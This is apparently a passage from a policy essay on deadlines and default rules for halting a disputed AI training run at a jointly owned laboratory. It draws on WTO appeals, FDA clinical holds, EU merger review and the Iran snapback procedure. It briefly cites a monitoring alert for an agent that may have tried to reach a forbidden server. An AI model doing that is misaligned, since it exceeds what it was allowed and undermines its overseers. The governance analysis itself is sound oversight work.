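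Adding days to the later halt works only if that halt would otherwise end. If the ruling stops the run for good, there is nothing to extend. If training can restart once safeguards are ready, as OpenAI's framework provides, the extra days would keep the run idle after the safety work was finished. That is a real drawback, and the panel members may be tempted to waive the extra days. A day of training now may also be worth much more than a day later if the developer is trying to reach the market first. The extra days should match only the extensions that the developer requested, or the developer would be penalized for the panel's own delays.

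The extra halt suits a laboratory that several states own jointly, because the other members can themselves keep the machines switched off. It suits a treaty between separate national programmes less well, because the government that lost the ruling would have to enforce the halt on its own laboratory.

The remedy states have tried is to consent in advance. After the Appellate Body stopped working, some WTO members agreed to send appeals in future disputes among themselves to binding arbitration. Pahis explains that a government has reason to want a fair procedure before a dispute, when it doesn't know whether it will be complaining or defending, but has reason to prefer no working appeals body once it is defending a measure. In the first appeal between members of the arrangement, over Colombian duties on frozen fries, the arbitrators gave the parties their award 74 days after Colombia appealed.

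By March 2026 the arrangement covered 61 WTO members and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Two appeals are a small test, although the WTO's director-general argues that the members' promise not to block each other's rulings matters more than the number of appeals. In a dispute with an outsider, a member can still block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. China has taken part in the arrangement since it began, and the United States has stayed out. The joint laboratory can make the same promise a condition of joining, but it has to do so before members learn from the first contested finding which side they will be on.

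## What should happen if the deadline passes without a ruling?

A deadline limits how long one side can benefit from stalling, but it can give the other side a reason to stall. If training continues for 30 days and then stops automatically, a member that wants a halt only has to prevent a ruling until day 30. The developer can use the same tactic if training is halted at first and resumes automatically on day 30.

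The table shows who benefits from each change of default, meaning a switch that happens when a fixed deadline passes without a ruling.

| Change of default | Who needs a ruling in time | Who gains if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues, then halts | The developer | Rivals and members that want a halt |
| Training halts, then continues | Members that want a halt | The developer |
| Partial freeze, then full halt, then training again | The developer before the halt begins; members that want a halt before it ends | Rivals when the halt begins; the developer when it ends |

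In a step-by-step scheme, a patient party cares most about the last step. A developer that knows training will eventually resume may accept a freeze and a halt to reach that point.

### Why change the default at all?

If the evaluators have learned nothing by the deadline, the default with the least expected harm is usually the same as it was at the start of the dispute. The main reason to change the default is to make a ruling more likely.

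In the earlier example, a day of wrongful halting does harm D, a day of wrongful training does 10D, and a freeze prevents 80% of the harm from wrongful training while doing 30% of the harm of a wrongful halt. If there is a 20% chance that the crossing is real, the expected harm is 0.64D per day of freeze and 0.8D per day of full halt. A 40-day freeze then does 25.6D of expected harm, and switching to a full halt after day 30 raises this to 27.2D. But if the prospect of a halt leads the parties to get a ruling by day 30, the total is only 19.2D. The switch is worth having if it does this in more than one in five of the disputes that would otherwise last 40 days.

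It could also backfire by encouraging members to block the ruling if they want a halt. The pressure therefore has to fall on whoever can cause the delay at each stage. Early in a dispute, this is usually the developer, because it holds the evidence, but later it is the members, because they vote on the ruling.

### When silence lets the activity go ahead

An American drug trial cannot begin until the company has filed an application with the FDA and the application has taken effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), this happens 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", so the trial can begin if the FDA does nothing.

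This protects companies from a slow regulator, but the regulator then has to be able to stop a trial quickly. When the FDA wrote its rules on holds, some companies and other commenters asked to talk with the reviewer before a hold took effect. One proposed that most holds wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA answered in *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations* that its procedures had to fit the short time reviewers have. If holds had waited for appeals, a trial could have started by default while the company was still contesting the order to stop it.

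A company can't always start a trial when the FDA misses its deadline. Emergency studies that enrol patients who can't give consent need the FDA's written authorisation, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile (2025), even if the agency takes longer than the 30 days it has to decide. A company also needs the FDA's permission to resume a trial after a hold. Since the late 1990s the FDA has had to reply within 30 days once the company has fully answered the concerns behind the hold, according to FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999), but the company can't resume if no reply comes. MIRI's draft treaty similarly distinguishes between starting a training run and restarting one after a pause.

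European merger control, as in the Illumina case, also starts by halting the merger until the Commission clears it or the law presumes that it has (European Commission, 2021). Better Regulation's *Article 10 Time limits for initiating proceedings and for decisions* (2004) gives the Commission 25 working days for the first phase, or 35 if a member state asks to take over the case or the companies offer commitments to address the Commission's concerns. If the Commission misses the deadline, the merger counts as cleared.

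The merging companies would benefit if the deadline passed without a decision, so the review period doesn't start until the Commission has a complete notification. The Commission can also pause it later in some cases if a company is responsible for missing information. Both rules work because the merger is on hold in the meantime, so a company that leaves out a document only delays its own merger.

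Where training continues by default during a dispute, starting the clock only once the evaluators have a complete file would let the developer put off the deadline by withholding one training log. A charter can make the clock wait for a complete file only if training has stopped or the developer faces some other penalty for each day the file is incomplete.

### When silence brings a restriction back

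Under the 2015 nuclear deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the United Nations lifted sanctions. The relief continued by default until someone made a formal complaint. The Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* allowed any country in the deal to notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted it, the old sanctions would return automatically after the thirtieth day, a mechanism known as snapback.

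Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so Russia or China could have blocked an ordinary proposal to restore sanctions. But the motion was to continue sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could block it.

Under the same resolution, silence had the opposite effect for certain nuclear-related projects. The Joint Commission, the deal's governing body, reviewed each proposal, and its recommendation counted as approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days. The joint laboratory's charter could likewise specify the effect of silence separately for each decision.

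Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that the Council rejected continued relief on 19 September, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same vote a week later. The 30 days ended on 27 September, and the three European governments and the United States regarded the sanctions as back in force.

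Nobody needed to veto the resolution, because it got four votes and needed at least nine. But it still mattered that the vote was on keeping the relief rather than restoring the sanctions. The nine members that voted against the relief would have been just enough to pass an ordinary resolution restoring the sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

The deadline may also have produced some cooperation. Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 9 September, 12 days after the notice. Russia called this serious progress. France complained that Iran still hadn't resumed cooperation or been open about the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). A developer facing an automatic halt could likewise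 hand over enough material to claim cooperation, but too little for the evaluators to reach a conclusion.

### Who starts the clock?

Russia and China argued that the 30 days had never validly begun. Before that period, the deal gave the Joint Commission 15 days to resolve a complaint, foreign ministers or a three-person advisory board another 15, and the Commission up to five more to consider the board's opinion. The Europeans invoked this procedure on 14 January 2020. But officials cited by Asharq Al-Awsat weren't sure when the first 15 days should start, because Iran hadn't formally recognised the process.

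The participants could extend the time by consensus, and on 4 February they extended it indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. *Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM)*, a chronology from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), shows that the dispute was still unresolved in October 2023. When the Europeans notified the Council, the 35-day procedure had lasted more than five and a half years. By then, IAEA inspectors had found that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the deal's limit.

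Two weeks before the notice, Russia argued in a letter published by the United Nations (2025) that the process had to start with a referral under the deal. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) sets out the rest of the argument. Russia said that the Joint Commission had never decided to activate the dispute procedure and that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. Iran said nobody had exhausted the procedure. The Europeans replied that they had activated it in 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this the same day.

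Britain also argued that the resolution required only the notification. That is the more natural reading, because the paragraph that sets the 30-day limit doesn't mention any earlier step. The objection has some basis, because the deal required a complaining country to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure. But if every participant had to accept that the procedure had begun, Iran could have prevented snapback forever by refusing to accept that it had.

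In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States claimed that it could still trigger snapback because the resolution named it as a participant. It argued that this gave it a "fixed right" that leaving the deal couldn't remove (United Nations, 2020). Most members of the Council disagreed, and the attempt failed. The joint laboratory's charter should specify whether a member that has withdrawn can still file a report.

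The disagreement over the 2025 notice has continued past the deadline. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025 unless the sanctions had already returned, so each side believes it followed the text. On 10 September 2026 Russia forced a vote on whether the Council could meet on the subject, according to Guinee360's *Nucléaire iranien* (2026). Russia lost by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions. A week later Russia and China vetoed a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions.

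The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the two countries had also rejected eight candidates for the panel. The sanctions committee had no chair and couldn't do any work, because the Council's members hadn't agreed on who should lead its committees. Britain insisted that the sanctions remained binding on every country. The Council's inaction had restored the sanctions, at least in the view of the countries that wanted them, but appointing anyone to monitor them required action.

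An automatic halt at the joint laboratory could fail in the same way if it depended on a later vote to choose inspectors or fund their work. The members should appoint the inspectors in advance and authorise them to disconnect the training cluster when the deadline passes. They should also agree that challenging the validity of a report doesn't suspend the deadline. The body that makes the final ruling can decide that challenge along with the rest of the dispute.

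### Getting the evidence in time

Evaluators can't meet a deadline if they are still waiting for access to the model. The Iran deal, which the UN Security Council endorsed in an annex to the same resolution, set a separate time limit for access to suspicious sites. The IAEA and Iran had 14 days from the request to agree on access. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more to do it, for a total of 24 days.

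The IAEA had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification before it could request access, as Alterman points out in an analysis for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, so the countdown started late. The procedure set no time limit for Iran's answers.

The Joint Commission could also fail to reach a decision, because any advice needed at least five of its eight votes. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, noted that the United States and the Europeans together had five votes. After the United States left in 2018, the Europeans had four and would have needed support from China, Russia or Iran. The procedure had no rule for what would happen if fewer than five members agreed. A country could have treated the impasse as a breach, but it would then have faced the 35-day dispute procedure and the 30-day clock. With the original 24 days, the total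 would have been 89 days even if nobody asked for more time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it much harder to block access. When a member requests a "challenge inspection" of another member's site, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. Council members can object only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. No country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a government determined to resist.

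The joint laboratory should model its access rule on the Chemical Weapons Convention and let the evaluators use the checkpoint and training logs unless seven of the nine directors object within 12 hours. With a 24-day wait that began on day 40, the evaluators would not get the checkpoint until day 64. Someone could delete the logs in minutes, so the laboratory's computers should copy the checkpoint and logs to a separate, protected store as soon as a report arrives.

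### Halts of half an hour and of three years

OpenAI's rule for security alerts is a small example of letting an activity continue by default, then halting it if a deadline passes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying, so the activity could run for about an hour after detection before anyone stops it.

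The deadline rightly puts pressure on the employees who receive the alert. They hold the logs, and because their employer presumably wants the work to continue, they have good reason to investigate quickly. They can often determine within half an hour whether, for example, an agent really tried to reach a forbidden server, but no team could settle a disputed capability finding that fast.

At the other extreme, the United States paused funding in October 2014 for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, the kind of research that can make a virus more dangerous or easier to spread. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy for reviewing such work. Officials exempted some projects, but the government didn't lift the pause until December 2017, 38 months after it began.

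That pause had a condition for ending it but no deadline, and the researchers who wanted it to end didn't control the condition. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold, also without an end date, but it controlled the condition for restarting and resumed the run ten days after announcing the hold. An open-ended halt can therefore be short, but its length depends on whether the people who can end it want to. At the joint laboratory, those people could include a rival government's directors.

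### A timetable for the joint laboratory

The timetable below begins with a partial freeze. RL stops, nobody uses the model for AI research, and testing continues in sealed environments. A registrar, an official who belongs to neither side, tracks the time. Day 0 of the dispute is the day of the report, which is day 40 of the run.

| Day of dispute | What should happen | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
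| 0 | The registrar logs the report and the partial freeze begins | The freeze applies even if a member challenges the report |
| 2 | The developer gives the evaluators everything on a list fixed in the charter | A full halt begins, and every later date moves back until the material arrives |
| 14 | The evaluators report their first new results | The freeze continues |
| 25 | The evaluators give their final results | They can take up to ten more days, once, and later dates move back |
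| 30 | The council rules, with at least six of nine votes | A full halt begins |
| 40 | The council votes on whether to renew the halt for 30 days | The halt lapses, and training resumes with a limit on computing |

The evaluators get 25 days because the two comparable cases took about that long. METR needed 22 days to reach preliminary results on GPT-5, and OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra. A 14-day limit would have been too short for either. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and in both the developer wanted the evaluation to succeed. Results are due on day 14 so that the council can clear the run at once if both teams agree that the model is below the threshold. The council should also rule then if the teams agree on the results and disagree only about the wording of the threshold, because more testing won't help.

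If training resumes on day 40 without a ruling, it starts from the saved checkpoint and may add at most 10% to the compute the run had already used. The evaluators then test the model again. In the earlier example of a run on the steep part of its curve, that much extra compute would take the model from 50% to 55% of its eventual gain.

**A stalling developer** can't gain by withholding the checkpoint or logs. From day 2 it would have to stop even the work that the freeze permits, and the clock would not run until it handed them over. The evaluators decide whether the file is complete, since the developer could otherwise hand over thousands of irrelevant pages and leave out the important ones. To keep the evaluators from abusing this power, they can ask only for items on the list.

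The developer's better strategy is to persuade four of the nine directors to block a ruling, then wait for the halt to lapse on day 40. This works only if the directors who want a halt don't have a majority, because a simple majority of the directors who vote can renew it. If five directors think the model has crossed the threshold, they are one vote short of a ruling but can still keep training stopped until day 70.

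A stalling rival has an incentive to block the ruling until day 30 because the freeze then becomes a full halt. In the earlier illustration of delay, each day of freeze was worth 3 to a rival, each day of full halt was worth 5, and fighting cost 50. If the council would otherwise have cleared the run on day 25, the rival gains five days of freeze and ten of halt, worth 65 in total, or 15 after the cost of fighting. With a 90% chance of losing, a penalty of 17 for losing is enough to deter it. If the rival also expects to win the renewal vote, it gains another 150, and the penalty must rise to about 183.

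The charter should therefore allow only one renewal. After day 70, six directors who want training to stay stopped can rule that the model crossed the threshold. If there aren't six votes by then, the rival can't keep the run stopped by prolonging the argument. It could file another report, but the registrar would reject one that relied on the same checkpoint and evidence.

A council with an empty seat might split four to four. If it makes no ruling by day 30, training stops completely. If the vote to renew the halt on day 40 is also tied, the halt lapses and the laboratory resumes limited training. A government therefore can't extend the halt just by refusing to fill its seat, although the empty seat could still deny one side a majority.

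The size of the required majority affects how much a deadlock matters. Suppose nine directors vote independently and at random every 30 days, and each motion needs six votes. A halt that lapses unless they renew it would last about ten more days on average if they could renew it repeatedly, while one that stays until they lift it would last about 88 more. With a simple majority, either halt would last another 30 days on average. Real directors vote more consistently, but the comparison is a good reason to use a simple majority for the renewal vote even though the final ruling needs six.

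Members that fear a catastrophe during training may still refuse to let a halt lapse on a tied vote. They could ask for the halt to stay in place until a majority lifts it, but a tie or a council that can't meet would then keep the run stopped indefinitely. As a compromise, a tie on day 40 could go to an arbitrator whom the members had chosen before any dispute, and who would have ten days to renew the halt or allow limited training. The charter would still need a rule for what happens if the arbitrator doesn't decide in time.
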